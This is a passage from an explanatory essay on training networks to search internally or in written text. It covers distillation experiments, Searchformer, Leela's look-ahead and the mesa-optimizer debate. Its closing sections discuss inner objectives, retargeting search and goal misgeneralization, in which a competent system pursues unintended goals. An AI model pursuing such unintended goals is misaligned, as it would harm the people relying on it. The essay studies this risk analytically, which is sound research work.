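1. Multiply 2 by 5 to get 10, which leaves 3 and 10. Their sum is 13 and their difference is 7, so go back to the start.
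2. Multiply 2 by 3 to get 6, which leaves 5 and 6. Their sum is 11 and their difference is 1, so go back again.
3. Add 2 and 3 to get 5, which leaves 5 and 5. Their sum is 10.

Result distillation keeps only the third line, so the model has to recognize immediately that adding 2 and 3 is the right start, even though multiplying 2 by 5 is tempting because it gives 10 at once. Trace distillation keeps all three lines, so the model can try the multiplication first, write down that it leads to 13 and 7, and go back. Each step takes one calculation and a check of the text so far.

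A model can also write out its steps without searching. But Saparov, Kim and He (2024) point out in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* that a model that has to avoid every wrong turn may need to search within a single run to choose its next step. A model that has learned to backtrack doesn't need to, because it can recover from a wrong turn by writing more tokens.

### Training on answers alone

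*Distilling System 2 into System 1* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested result distillation on the language model Llama-2-70B-chat. The model first answered questions by slow methods that write intermediate text. The researchers kept only answers on which the slow method was consistent, for example by taking the majority answer from several attempts. They then discarded the intermediate text and trained the same model to give the final answers directly.

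The table gives accuracy on four tasks. For judging, it gives the rate of agreement with human judges.

| Task | Direct answer | Slow method | Direct answer after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Tracking a coin through a series of flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Trivia questions with a misleading hint | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Judging which of two replies is better | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
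| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

Distillation worked on the first four tasks, and on three of them the distilled model beat its teacher. Selecting the training answers helped. In the judging task, the slow method lists criteria, scores the replies on each and averages the scores, using about 2,100 tokens. Yu and colleagues trained the model only on verdicts that stayed the same when the two replies were swapped. The distilled model needed four tokens and was less sensitive to the order of the replies.

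The 98 percent accuracy on the letter task is weaker evidence of distilled reasoning than it appears. When Yu and colleagues applied the same majority vote to the model's direct answers and trained on those, accuracy rose from 30 to 69.5 percent, so more than half of the improvement did not require a slow method. On the coin task, the distilled model's responses still averaged 50 tokens, which is long for a yes or no, so they may still have included some of the working.

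Distillation achieved nothing on the mathematics problems. Yu and colleagues conclude that these problems need a very different kind of reasoning. A model can find the last letter of each word separately, while each step in a mathematics problem often depends on the result of the one before, and this difference should matter. But the training was also poor, because it used only 7,461 examples and about 43 percent of their answers were wrong.

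Models can score much higher than 7 percent when answering directly. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, trained Mistral 7B, a model a tenth of the size, on the answers to 378,000 such problems. It then solved 38 percent of the test problems without writing any steps.

### Removing the steps gradually

Deng and colleagues then found a way to use the written steps in training without needing them afterwards. Their model first learns to write out all the steps. They then remove the steps a few tokens at a time, starting with the first, and train the model to produce the rest of the text without them.

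Their example is 12 × 34, with the digits written backwards so that the model can work from the units upwards. The intermediate step, 48 + 360, is written "8 4 + 0 6 3", and the answer, 408, is written "8 0 4". In the first stage, the model writes all six tokens of the intermediate step and then the answer. In the next stage, it leaves out the first token and starts from "4 + 0 6 3". After six such removals, it goes straight from the question to the answer.

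In symbols, let x be the question, z₁ to z_m the tokens of working, and y the answer. Once training has removed the first s tokens, it minimizes

−log P(y, z_(s+1), …, z_m | x),

where P is the probability that the model gives to the remaining text. When s reaches m, only the answer is left, and the loss is the same as in result distillation. The difference is in where the network starts, because it already has weights that solve the problem with slightly more help.

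The researchers tried this on GPT-2 Small, a network of 117 million parameters and 12 layers. The table gives its accuracy when multiplying two numbers of equal length:

| Training | 4 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full working, written out | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Working removed gradually | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |

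The full working for nine-digit multiplication takes 246 tokens, far more than the network's 12 layers. But the partial products don't depend on each other, so the network can compute them in parallel and doesn't need a separate layer for each step. It also writes the answer one digit at a time, so it runs through all its layers again for each digit. Skipping the working made the network about 11 times as fast.

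With 11-digit numbers, the model could no longer multiply without writing out at least some of its steps. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity, but the cause may be the training. They cite a method designed for arithmetic that taught a network of the same size to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits without written steps. Their own training was also unstable. It failed on seven-digit numbers when they removed 16 tokens in each pass through the data instead of 8. In one case, two runs differed only in their random starting point, and one succeeded while the other failed.

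*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, trained a network to predict the internal activity of a teacher network that writes out its steps. In Deng and colleagues' comparison, this method reached 97 percent accuracy on four-digit numbers but only 10 percent on five-digit numbers.

### How much of the benefit survives in school mathematics

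Multiplication follows a fixed procedure, while a word problem requires the model to choose which operations to perform. On GSM8K, gradual removal helped less:

| Model | Steps written out | Trained on answers only | Steps removed gradually | Share of the benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41% | 13% | 30% | 61% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44% | 17% | 35% | 67% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 74% | 28% | 31% | 7% |
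| Mistral 7B | 68% | 38% | 51% | 43% |

The last column shows the gain from gradual removal over training on answers alone, divided by the gain from writing the steps out. For Mistral, this is (51 − 38)/(68 − 38), or 43 percent. Unlike a share of Elo points, this ratio has a natural baseline, since both gains are measured from the same model answering directly. The two larger models kept a smaller share, but four models are too few to show whether size was the reason.

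Later methods let a model take several steps in its internal vectors before it answers, without turning them into words. According to *SIM-CoT* (2025), these methods differ mainly in what they supervise during training. Coconut supervises only the answer, CODI learns from a whole line of reasoning, and SIM-CoT supervises every hidden step, which makes training more stable. Such a model writes no reasoning, but it still runs extra rounds of computation, as the recurrent Sokoban agents do, so its success wouldn't show that a single run of the network is enough.

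None of these tasks tests search very directly. Multiplication involves no alternatives to compare, and a school problem usually has an obvious next step. The experiments show that a network can learn to do some multi-step calculations internally, which is easier than learning to do a search internally when its length depends on how many options fail.

### Training on the record of a search

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, compared training on solutions with training on search traces, using Countdown problems with four numbers. They wrote 12 simple search programs and ran them on 500,000 problems. They trained one network with 250 million parameters on the resulting traces, about 57 percent of which ended in a solution, and another of the same size only on correct solutions, one per problem.

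The network trained on traces solved 51.3 percent of new problems, and the one trained on solutions solved 25.7 percent. Both networks wrote out their arithmetic, so the comparison isolates the value of recording failed attempts and recoveries from the value of writing in general. The traces are also longer, so the network does more computation per problem.

The searching network did slightly worse than the average of the programs it had learned from, though its task was harder. The programs could use ordinary code for the arithmetic and for keeping track of the remaining numbers, while the network did both itself and made about two arithmetic errors per trace. The positions it visited most closely matched those of a depth-first program, but the similarity was only 0.57 on a scale where 1 means identical, so it wasn't simply copying one program.

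Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in "Beyond A*", used traces of A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. A* keeps a list of candidate positions. It scores each one by adding the distance travelled so far to an estimate of the distance left, and it always examines the candidate with the lowest score next. The trace records when a position joins the list, when the algorithm examines it, and both distances. So it contains the candidates, their scores and the choice between them, which are the main parts of a selection loop.

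On mazes, networks trained on traces found the best path more often than networks trained only on solutions, although the solution-only networks were five to ten times as large and had ten times as many training examples. In more than 90 percent of new mazes, the networks trained on traces reproduced a trace of thousands of tokens without error. With enough training data, however, the largest solution-only network caught up with the weakest network trained on traces, so part of the advantage of traces is that a network can learn from fewer examples.

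Lehnert and colleagues then trained the network to search more efficiently. They had it write several traces for each training problem and kept any trace that reached an optimal plan in fewer tokens than the original. They trained the network on these shorter traces, repeated the process, and called the result Searchformer. It solved 93.7 percent of new Sokoban puzzles optimally and used up to 26.8 percent fewer search steps on average than the A* program that supplied its first traces.

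Searchformer's searches are shorter than A*'s, but it doesn't use less computation or solve puzzles more reliably. It has to write several tokens for every search step and run its whole network for each token, while A* needs only a few ordinary program operations per step. A* also finds an optimal plan for every solvable puzzle if it has enough time. The more interesting result is that the network changed the search it had learned instead of only imitating it.

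### Searching in text and searching from outside

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, tried both external and internal search with one 2.7-billion-parameter language model trained only on game data. In its basic form, the model lists the legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate. This is one-step selection using action-values learned mostly from Stockfish.

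In external search, ordinary code runs MCTS and uses the model to suggest promising moves, estimate values and even predict the board after each move. The table gives the chess ratings. The last column is the expected score against the model without search, calculated from the tournament ratings.

| Simulations per move | Tournament Elo | Estimated external Elo | Expected score against no search |
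|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1367 | 2923 | 50% |
| 100 | 1435 | 2988 | 60% |
| 250 | 1542 | 3088 | 73% |
| 500 | 1592 | 3131 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 1633 | 3157 | 82% |
| 2,000 | 1707 | 3209 | 88% |

The external ratings are on a scale for fast chess, and Schultz and colleagues warn that their searching players would be too slow for those time limits.

Search helped this model less than it helped Leela, which gained 440 points going from one-step selection to 400 simulations. A strong starting policy may leave less to gain, and the two tournaments had different opponents. In Connect Four, 100 simulations added 244 points, but the searching version also used a better method for reading the model's value estimates.

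In the other form, which Schultz and colleagues call internal search, the model writes the whole search as text. Despite the name, it therefore isn't explicit internal search. They fine-tuned the model on search trees turned into text, with Stockfish's evaluations of the positions. For each decision, the prompt sets how many moves to consider and how far to follow them. The model then writes out positions and values, passes the results back up the tree and chooses a move.

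In one position, the model preferred a move to d6 before it wrote out any search. It then wrote out its three best moves, examined the position after each one, and found that a capture on g6 was the only winning move.

The model's rating rose with the size of the written tree. The largest tree Schultz and colleagues tested followed four moves at each of two levels, for a total of 20 positions (4 + 16). The model wrote a tree of the requested shape in 99.6 percent of 5,980 test positions. To rate this version, they ended each game once one side had a decisive advantage, because the written search tended to wander in won positions. Its ratings are therefore not directly comparable with those in the table.

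### Reinforcement learning on reasoning as expert iteration

Training a model by rewarding correct written reasoning works much like expert iteration. The model writes many attempts at each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct attempts more likely. The improved model then writes the next round of attempts.

Gandhi and colleagues applied a simple version called STaR to their Countdown network. They collected 100,000 correct traces from the network, trained it on them, and repeated this until its accuracy stopped rising. They also tried a method that used a value network and rewarded solving problems in fewer steps. The improved networks solved 36 percent of the problems that the original search programs had failed to solve, including some that none of the programs could solve.

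This resembles how Hex apprentices overtook earlier experts, but the programs here were deliberately weak. With four numbers, there are 6 pairs to choose from at the first step, 3 at the second and 1 at the third, with 4 possible operations each time. That makes 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 sequences, and a computer could check them all in a moment.

To see where the improvement comes from, suppose a model solves a problem in 5 percent of its attempts. The chance that at least one of 32 independent attempts succeeds is

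1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81 percent.

If p(z) is the probability that the model writes attempt z, and C is its total probability of writing a correct one, then keeping only correct attempts gives the distribution

q(z) = p(z)/C for correct attempts, and 0 for the rest.

The sampling and checking together act as the expert, and q corresponds to the visit-count target. A model that learned q perfectly would solve this problem on its first attempt, but that attempt would still contain written reasoning. The cycle therefore distils the search over attempts into the model and leaves the search within each attempt in the text.

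AlphaZero's training pushes the network towards answering in a single run, while rewarding written reasoning can push a language model towards longer computation. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) reports that models rewarded only for correct results can learn to spend more computation on a question without being told to. To get shorter reasoning, engineers have to select for it, as Lehnert and colleagues did.

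MCTS also finds improvements differently, because each simulation uses what earlier ones found, while the model's attempts are independent. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 32 attempts will almost certainly all fail, leaving no correct attempt to keep.

A correct final answer also doesn't show which step mattered. A chess search gives each position its own label, but the simplest training on reasoning gives equal credit to every token of a successful attempt, including tokens in mistakes that the model later corrected. This can help a model learn to search, because the corrections stay in the data, but it also rewards faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. A value network that estimates the chance of success partway through an attempt, like the one Gandhi and colleagues tried, brings the method closer to AlphaZero.

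Easy problems can also dominate the data. If the model attempts each problem 32 times, a problem it solves 90 percent of the time supplies about 29 correct attempts, while one it solves 5 percent of the time supplies fewer than two on average. AlphaZero avoids this imbalance because each position gets one label. For language models, engineers can correct it by limiting how many attempts they keep per problem.

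### What large models solve without written steps

Deng and colleagues also tested two larger models that they had not trained, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, by showing each five examples and then asking for an answer with or without written steps:

| Task | GPT-3.5, no steps | GPT-3.5, with steps | GPT-4, no steps | GPT-4, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3% | 62% | 44% | 91% |
| Multiplication, 4 digits | 2% | 43% | 4% | 77% |
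| Multiplication, 5 digits | 0% | 5% | 0% | 44% |

On the school problems, GPT-4 without written steps scored 41 points higher than GPT-3.5 and was almost half as accurate as when it wrote out its steps. Its accuracy on multiplication without written steps hardly improved. A better model seems able to answer short, familiar problems directly but still needs to write out long calculations. Familiarity may explain part of the gain, since the training data could have included similar school problems.

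Results from two old models aren't enough to establish how fast direct answers are improving, and frontier models may do much better. Many comparisons between newer models don't measure this ability either. For example, *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) compares conventional models with models trained for long reasoning, testing nine models on mathematics, calendar planning, navigation and other tasks. Conventional models can also write out steps, so this comparison doesn't measure how much written reasoning improves answers. To measure that, a test has to give one model the same questions twice and forbid all intermediate text in one of the runs.

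### Small transformers that learn to search, up to a point

Saparov and colleagues tested whether training can teach a model to search within a single run when the data are as favourable as possible. Each problem lists the one-way connections between points in a small network and names a start and a goal. The model must give the next point on a path to the goal. Difficulty depends on lookahead, roughly the number of steps the model must follow before it can tell the right path from a dead end.

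Performance depended heavily on the training data. Randomly generated graphs usually require a lookahead of only one or two steps, and a transformer trained on them did badly on harder cases. The researchers then generated graphs in which all lookaheads were equally common and simple shortcuts didn't work. After training on 883 million examples, a transformer with only six layers was almost perfect on graphs of up to 41 points. Another transformer, trained on lookaheads of up to 12 steps, could also handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

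Saparov and colleagues traced which internal operations affected the answers and found that the successful models used a form of path doubling, in which successive layers merge sets of reachable points. Training can thus find the kind of algorithm that Merrill and Sabharwal constructed by hand. The models didn't always merge the largest sets available, which helps explain why one of them failed on longer paths. They had more layers than their training problems required, so they could solve those problems without using each layer fully.

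This algorithm goes well beyond heuristics, but it is simpler than the search a chess player needs, because the model never has to compare outcomes or account for an opponent's replies.

With a fixed amount of training, the share of eight-layer models that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 points, larger models reached a mediocre solution sooner but showed no clear advantage in finding the correct one. In theory, a modest number of layers can search much larger graphs, so the obstacle here appears to be training.

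Writing out the steps helped less than one might expect. Saparov and colleagues trained models to continue a depth-first search one step at a time, given the graph and the points visited so far. Three layers were enough for every graph size they tried, but larger graphs made the task harder to learn. Larger models needed fewer training examples but not less total computation.

Searchformer's long and accurate traces are compatible with this, because a written search is easier to learn when the text records the information needed for the next step. Searchformer's mazes and puzzles lie on a grid, where coordinates show which squares are neighbours, and its traces state the two distances for every candidate. Saparov and colleagues' models, by contrast, had to find each connection in a shuffled list and work out from the history which points still had unvisited neighbours.

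Saparov and colleagues used very small models, mostly with 16 numbers per token in each layer, and they accept that much larger ones might still learn to search. They also suggest starting training on easy graphs and gradually making them harder, or using a network that repeats the same layers. The 2025 work on graph connectivity mentioned earlier supports their emphasis on data. Ordinary text and game records are full of the shortcuts that Saparov and colleagues removed.

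## Would training still build a search loop inside the network?

Leela's policy network looks ahead, but nobody has shown that it runs a selection loop. Partial look-ahead could be a stage on the way to a loop, or it could be as far as training goes. Most arguments about this start from gradient descent, which trains a network through many small parameter changes, each chosen because it lowers the loss immediately. A change that would help only after a hundred others can't be chosen for that later benefit.

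### A loop needs all its parts

A selection loop has to generate candidates, predict their outcomes, evaluate those outcomes and select among the candidates. Predicting outcomes accurately doesn't help a chess player that never evaluates them, while a heuristic for knight forks lowers the loss as soon as it appears. Hubinger and colleagues call this a problem of reachability, because gradient descent finds an algorithm only if a fairly steady series of improvements leads to it. They suspect that much of an optimization algorithm must be in place before performance starts to improve.

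An invented example illustrates the size of the obstacle. Each of the four parts has a quality between 0 and 1, and the benefit of the loop is the product of the four qualities. When every part is at 0.1, raising one of them to 0.2 adds 0.1 × 0.1³ = 0.0001. When every part is at 0.9, raising one to 1.0 adds 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.0729, or 729 times as much. A heuristic that adds 0.01 would therefore help more than improving a part at first, though less once the parts are good. Training starts from a random network, where all the parts are bad.

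The best answer is that a chess network needs most of these parts anyway. Any policy has to propose candidate moves, and its output already ranks them. Leela's network also learns to estimate who is winning. Predicting outcomes is the only part without its own training label, and the look-ahead experiments suggest that the network has partly learned to do it anyway. In the toy model, the parts would then start well above 0.1, and training would mainly have to connect them. Experiments on Leela support the premise that the parts exist separately, but how little a half-connected loop would help is conjecture.

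### When code outside the network does the searching

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that hard-coded search, such as MCTS, reduces the benefit of learning to search internally. This is plausible for the complete AlphaZero program, because the policy only has to direct the search towards a few good moves, and the search corrects many of the policy's mistakes.

But the policy's loss doesn't reflect those corrections. Training compares the visit-count label with the network's single-pass output, so a network that reproduced the search internally would lower its loss, even if the external search would have repaired the same errors during play. The argument applies better to a system like TreeQN, which has a built-in tree search. Its training computes the loss from the output of that search, so mistakes that the search repairs don't increase the loss.

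External search could still make an internal loop less useful by teaching the network to recognize won positions without following a line to its end. The Sokoban agents learned to plan with no search to imitate, which fits this idea, but their recurrent design could also explain why they learned to plan. Whether an external search encourages or discourages an internal one remains conjecture until someone trains the same network with and without search labels and compares what develops inside.

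### A fixed budget of computation

Ivan Vendrov's post *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) compares gradient descent with a human programmer. Programmers often write searches because they like short programs that solve a problem exactly, and computer time costs less than their own. Gradient descent instead favors the best approximate answer within fixed limits on computation and memory. Vendrov's example limits are 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. A network that examines candidates has less computation and memory left for improving its direct judgement.

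In Leela, the small search sketched earlier, with three moves and three replies to each, would take ten of the network's fifteen layers and leave five for evaluating the position. Sandmann and colleagues rated Leela's first five layers at only about 900 Elo. Five layers trained for this job could probably do better, but a search loop with a poor evaluator could easily play worse than fifteen layers of good heuristics.

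However, the budget only limits how much computation the network can use. Hubinger and colleagues expected a penalty on running time to favour heuristics computed in advance, and offered the "speculative conjecture" that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem can't be a mesa-optimizer. Ordinary training has no such penalty. As Vendrov noted in the discussion of his post, it holds time and memory fixed, so a network gains nothing by leaving layers idle. An internal search loop only has to be more useful than whatever else those layers could do.

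John Wentworth gave the most effective reply in *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022). He argued that efficient search seldom lists and scores whole plans. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store first finds a free hour in the calendar, which rules out most plans without checking them one by one. A general way to find such shortcuts is to ignore some constraints, solve the easier problem, and use its solution as a guide. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which A* can use to prioritize which paths to explore.

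Vendrov accepted much of this. He wrote that the post made him think inner algorithms like A* were substantially more likely, despite the resources they need, and he added the post to the caveats in his own. Wentworth also argued that solving subproblems favours one search procedure that the network can call repeatedly, but Vendrov accepted this only for recurrent networks. *Searching for Search* (2022) points out that a transformer would have to learn its evaluator again for each round. An evaluator with a million parameters, used in five rounds, would take up a million parameters in a recurrent network and five million in a transformer.

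Part of this dispute is about what "search" means. Vendrov uses the word for evaluating candidates and returning the best, which is close to a selection loop. He expected that AlphaZero's policy network doesn't do this, though he found the case confusing. A reader with a broader definition replied that the network "definitely performs search". Wentworth means a process that accepts any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan for it. Leela's policy network receives a board but no goal, so it can't be given a different one, such as losing its queen as quickly as possible. Its look-ahead alone therefore doesn't make it a general search in Wentworth's sense.

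### The errors that heuristics leave behind

Training might still build a search loop because heuristics have diminishing returns. Common heuristics remove the easy errors first, so a growing share of the remaining loss should come from positions that require exact lookahead.

Suppose that ordinary positions contribute 90 units of loss and lookahead positions contribute 10. Each round of new heuristics halves the loss from ordinary positions but cuts the loss from lookahead positions by only 5 percent. After five rounds, ordinary positions contribute 2.8 units and lookahead positions 7.7. Lookahead positions now account for 73 percent of the loss, up from 10 percent, so most of what training can still gain is in those positions.

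Leela's layers give this some support. Sandmann and colleagues found that puzzle-solving improves much faster over the last layers than over the middle ones, up to 24.8 times as fast on the harder puzzles. The attention head that carries information back from a future move is in the same late part of the network. Commenting on Wentworth's post, Thane Ruthenis made the related argument that outside games, agents often face problems for which they couldn't have memorized even a nearly correct response, and that if failure is fatal, this directly favours general problem-solving. Training that rarely repeats an example has a similar but milder effect.

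But training on hard positions favours anything that lowers the loss on them, including narrower heuristics. In the example, the loss from lookahead positions fell from 10 to 7.7, so building a loop would now lower the loss by less than it would have at the start. The only change that favours a loop is weaker competition from easy heuristics. Errors also affect training only if the positions come up, so Leela could keep discarding winning sacrifices indefinitely if such puzzles never occur in its training games.

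It is an open question how a trained policy's loss is divided across training positions, but researchers could answer it fairly easily. They could group the positions by how much a longer search changes the preferred move, then track each group's loss during training.

### Search as a compact rule

Hubinger and colleagues argue that search generalizes well because it only has to find a good action for the present case, while training has to prepare for every case in advance. Their toy model has N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can supply P bits of optimization, where one bit halves the number of remaining options. It costs f(x) bits to produce a network that does x bits of optimization for itself at each decision. The rest of the training effort is spread over all N situations, so the total for each one is

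(P − f(x)) / N + x,

and training should favour the x that makes this largest. The next table uses P = 10,000 and an invented cost, f(x) = x², which can't exceed P.

| Kinds of situation, N | Best x | Bits per situation from training | Total per situation | Total with no internal search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

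Search contributes little of the optimization when there are ten kinds of situation, and all of it when there are a thousand. But a fixed number of layers weakens this effect. If the network can do at most 5 bits of optimization per decision, the total in the last row falls from 100 to about 15.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that every situation needs its own policy. This is false for chess, where the same forks and pins recur in a huge number of positions. Hubinger and colleagues themselves call several of their simplifications questionable. They also wrote in 2019 that an ordinary value-learning network that played chess well would plausibly have to learn something like tree search. Leela's raw policy now plays well, and researchers have found look-ahead in it but no tree search. This counts somewhat against the prediction, although Leela was trained on the results of search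 and the researchers could have missed a search loop.

Their second argument is about compression. A list of turns through a maze gets longer as the maze grows, while a program that finds paths through mazes stays the same length. If training is biased toward short descriptions, it might produce a general maze-solver even from a single long maze.

Vendrov replies that description length ignores how long a program takes to run, and that gradient descent selects for short descriptions only weakly, if at all. Training with a weight penalty favours small weights, and a large collection of heuristics can have small weights. In a 2022 comment on Wentworth's post, he added that engineers could shrink models like GPT-3 only about twofold before performance fell sharply, which would be surprising if training had found a very compact rule. That figure depends on the compression methods of the time.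 Lucius Bushnaq answered that the simplicity gradient descent selects for may be nearly equivalent to short description length. By his calculations, networks with fewer independent features have a wider range of parameters that work about equally well, so training should find them more easily. He wasn't sure that this matched description length, and Vendrov said that proving the two equivalent would bear directly on his own conclusion.

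Experiments support a preference for general solutions in some settings, and Vendrov himself cites a case where a weight penalty slowly replaced memorization with a general algorithm. The idea that the general solution would be a search is conjecture. Vendrov allows an exception for tasks such as randomized mazes, which have few regularities for heuristics to exploit. The graph experiments by Saparov, Kim and He fit this exception well, since their transformers handled hard cases only after the researchers removed simple shortcuts from the training data, whereas chess has many shortcuts.

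### Whether look-ahead leads on to a loop

The reachability problem would mostly disappear if every stage on the way to a search loop were useful. Following a single forced line can improve the choice of first move. Following two lines would help in more positions, and comparing their final positions would help in still more.

Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in Leela, which shows that gradient descent can achieve the first of these steps, and Cruz found signs of the second. So a network can learn partial look-ahead, and benefit from it, without a complete search loop.

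The network doesn't compare the values of the positions its candidate moves lead to, even though doing so would have helped. In the puzzles where Leela's last layers discard the solution, its value output nearly always favors the right move once each move is played on the board. The network could therefore evaluate the resulting positions well enough to choose better, but it didn't apply this evaluation to positions it had only predicted. Perhaps such positions were too rare in training to matter, or fifteen layers are too few to fit a second evaluation. There may also be no series of small improvements that leads to the comparison. The existing experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

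Partial look-ahead might also make training less likely to build a full search loop. If one predicted line and some good heuristics solve most forced positions, a loop could only help with the rest. In Leela, a learned preference for safe play sometimes overrides the look-ahead. This could plausibly happen if training had added each influence separately because each one lowered the loss.

The Sokoban agents are the best evidence that training can go further. The agent Bush and colleagues studied has only three layers, which it runs three times before every move, and it learned from 250 million steps of play. Its internal plans emerged in training together with its ability to benefit from extra thinking time. The researchers could read the plans about equally well from all three layers, so they think the agent refines a single plan step by step. Training could build such a refinement step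 gradually, because even a crude version can help and any improvement to it applies in every round.

A similar study of Leela, using saved copies of the network from different stages of training, could show whether the network starts comparing lines after it has learned to look ahead. This would be the most direct test of the gradual route.

### Behaving as if it had an objective

If training does not build a search loop, the policy has no internal objective by which it chooses, but it can still behave as if it had one. Hubinger and colleagues use the term behavioural objective for the goal that a system appears to pursue, judged from its behaviour alone. Any system has one in a trivial sense, since its goal can be described as behaving the way it does. For a policy distilled from a chess search, the obvious candidate is winning, because the search chose its moves in order to win and the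 policy reproduces most of them.

This description works only while the policy agrees with the search. Someone who saw Leela's policy network only in puzzles where it rejects a winning sacrifice might conclude that it values safety above winning. The policy doesn't seem to maximize either safety or winning.

The complete Leela engine differs from the raw policy because its search chooses moves by their value. If an engineer programmed it to count a draw as equal to a win, the search would start looking for ways to force draws, including some that never appeared in training. The raw policy would keep playing as before until someone retrained it or altered its internal activity.

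A purely amortized policy is therefore less able to find new means to an end, which is the main reason to think it safer. But it may also be harder to correct. *Searching for Search* mentions proposals to "retarget" a model's search, which would mean finding the internal search process and giving it a different goal. A purely amortized policy has no such process, so researchers would have to find and correct many separate tendencies, like Leela's preference for safe moves.

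Vendrov suggested that even if AlphaZero's policy network contains no search, it might fail in unfamiliar situations in the same ways as a search, because it learned to imitate one. The solutions that Leela's network discarded are partial evidence against this. The training search nearly always found them, so the network failed in a way that the search didn't.

### Could learned responses be as dangerous as a searcher?

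The post *Malign generalization without internal search* argues that a system can competently pursue the wrong thing by following fixed rules. Its example is a simulated lunar lander that trains only on red landing pads. The lander could simply fire its two thrusters at 45 and 50 percent to drift toward red ground on one side, and fire both at 35 percent when red ground is directly below. If it then encounters a blue landing pad and a red crater, it will steer skilfully into the crater, even though it never compares plans and contains no explicit objective.

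The post then extends the example to an agent that recognizes its situation and calls one of a vast number of routines, some of which can prove theorems or compute the fastest route to Paris. Such an agent could be very capable, and some of its routines might search internally, but the error would still come from the outer rules that determine which routine runs.

Hubinger replied that this is optimization with an objective that switches between cases, and that researchers could read such a switch fairly easily. He still thought a system needs optimization to be capable enough, across enough situations, to pose a serious risk, though he was "pretty uncertain about that". The post's author answered with the example of a person ordered to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. One could invent an objective that this person maximizes, but it would explain nothing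 beyond the instructions. A safety check that looks for a single well-defined objective would miss the problem in such an agent, as it would in the lander.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) drops the requirement of internal search. It defines the failure by behaviour and demonstrates it in several trained systems, which gives experimental support to the claim that a network can stay competent while pursuing an unintended goal. Because the definition doesn't specify the network's internal structure, the demonstrations can't by themselves show that fixed responses are enough to produce the most dangerous cases.

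The disagreement is about how much competence survives in new situations without search. In chess, the smallest ChessBench model could still play when its pieces started in shuffled places, but it lost about 500 rating points. One reader of the lunar lander post asked why humans evolved to search over actions if bundles of heuristics would have worked equally well. In the discussion of his own post, Vendrov credited human success mainly to language and imitation, which let people accumulate knowledge. His critic answered that people built steam engines without generations of trial and error, and that a bundle of heuristics could do the same only through a long evolutionary process.

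Expert iteration is such a process, and a fast one. Its searches try out enormous numbers of positions, and the policy is trained on the results, so it can play moves that no human taught it and that it didn't have to discover itself. A policy without an internal search loop could therefore carry out dangerous strategies that a search found during training. If circumstances changed, it would be much less able to devise another one unless it could write out its reasoning or call an external search.
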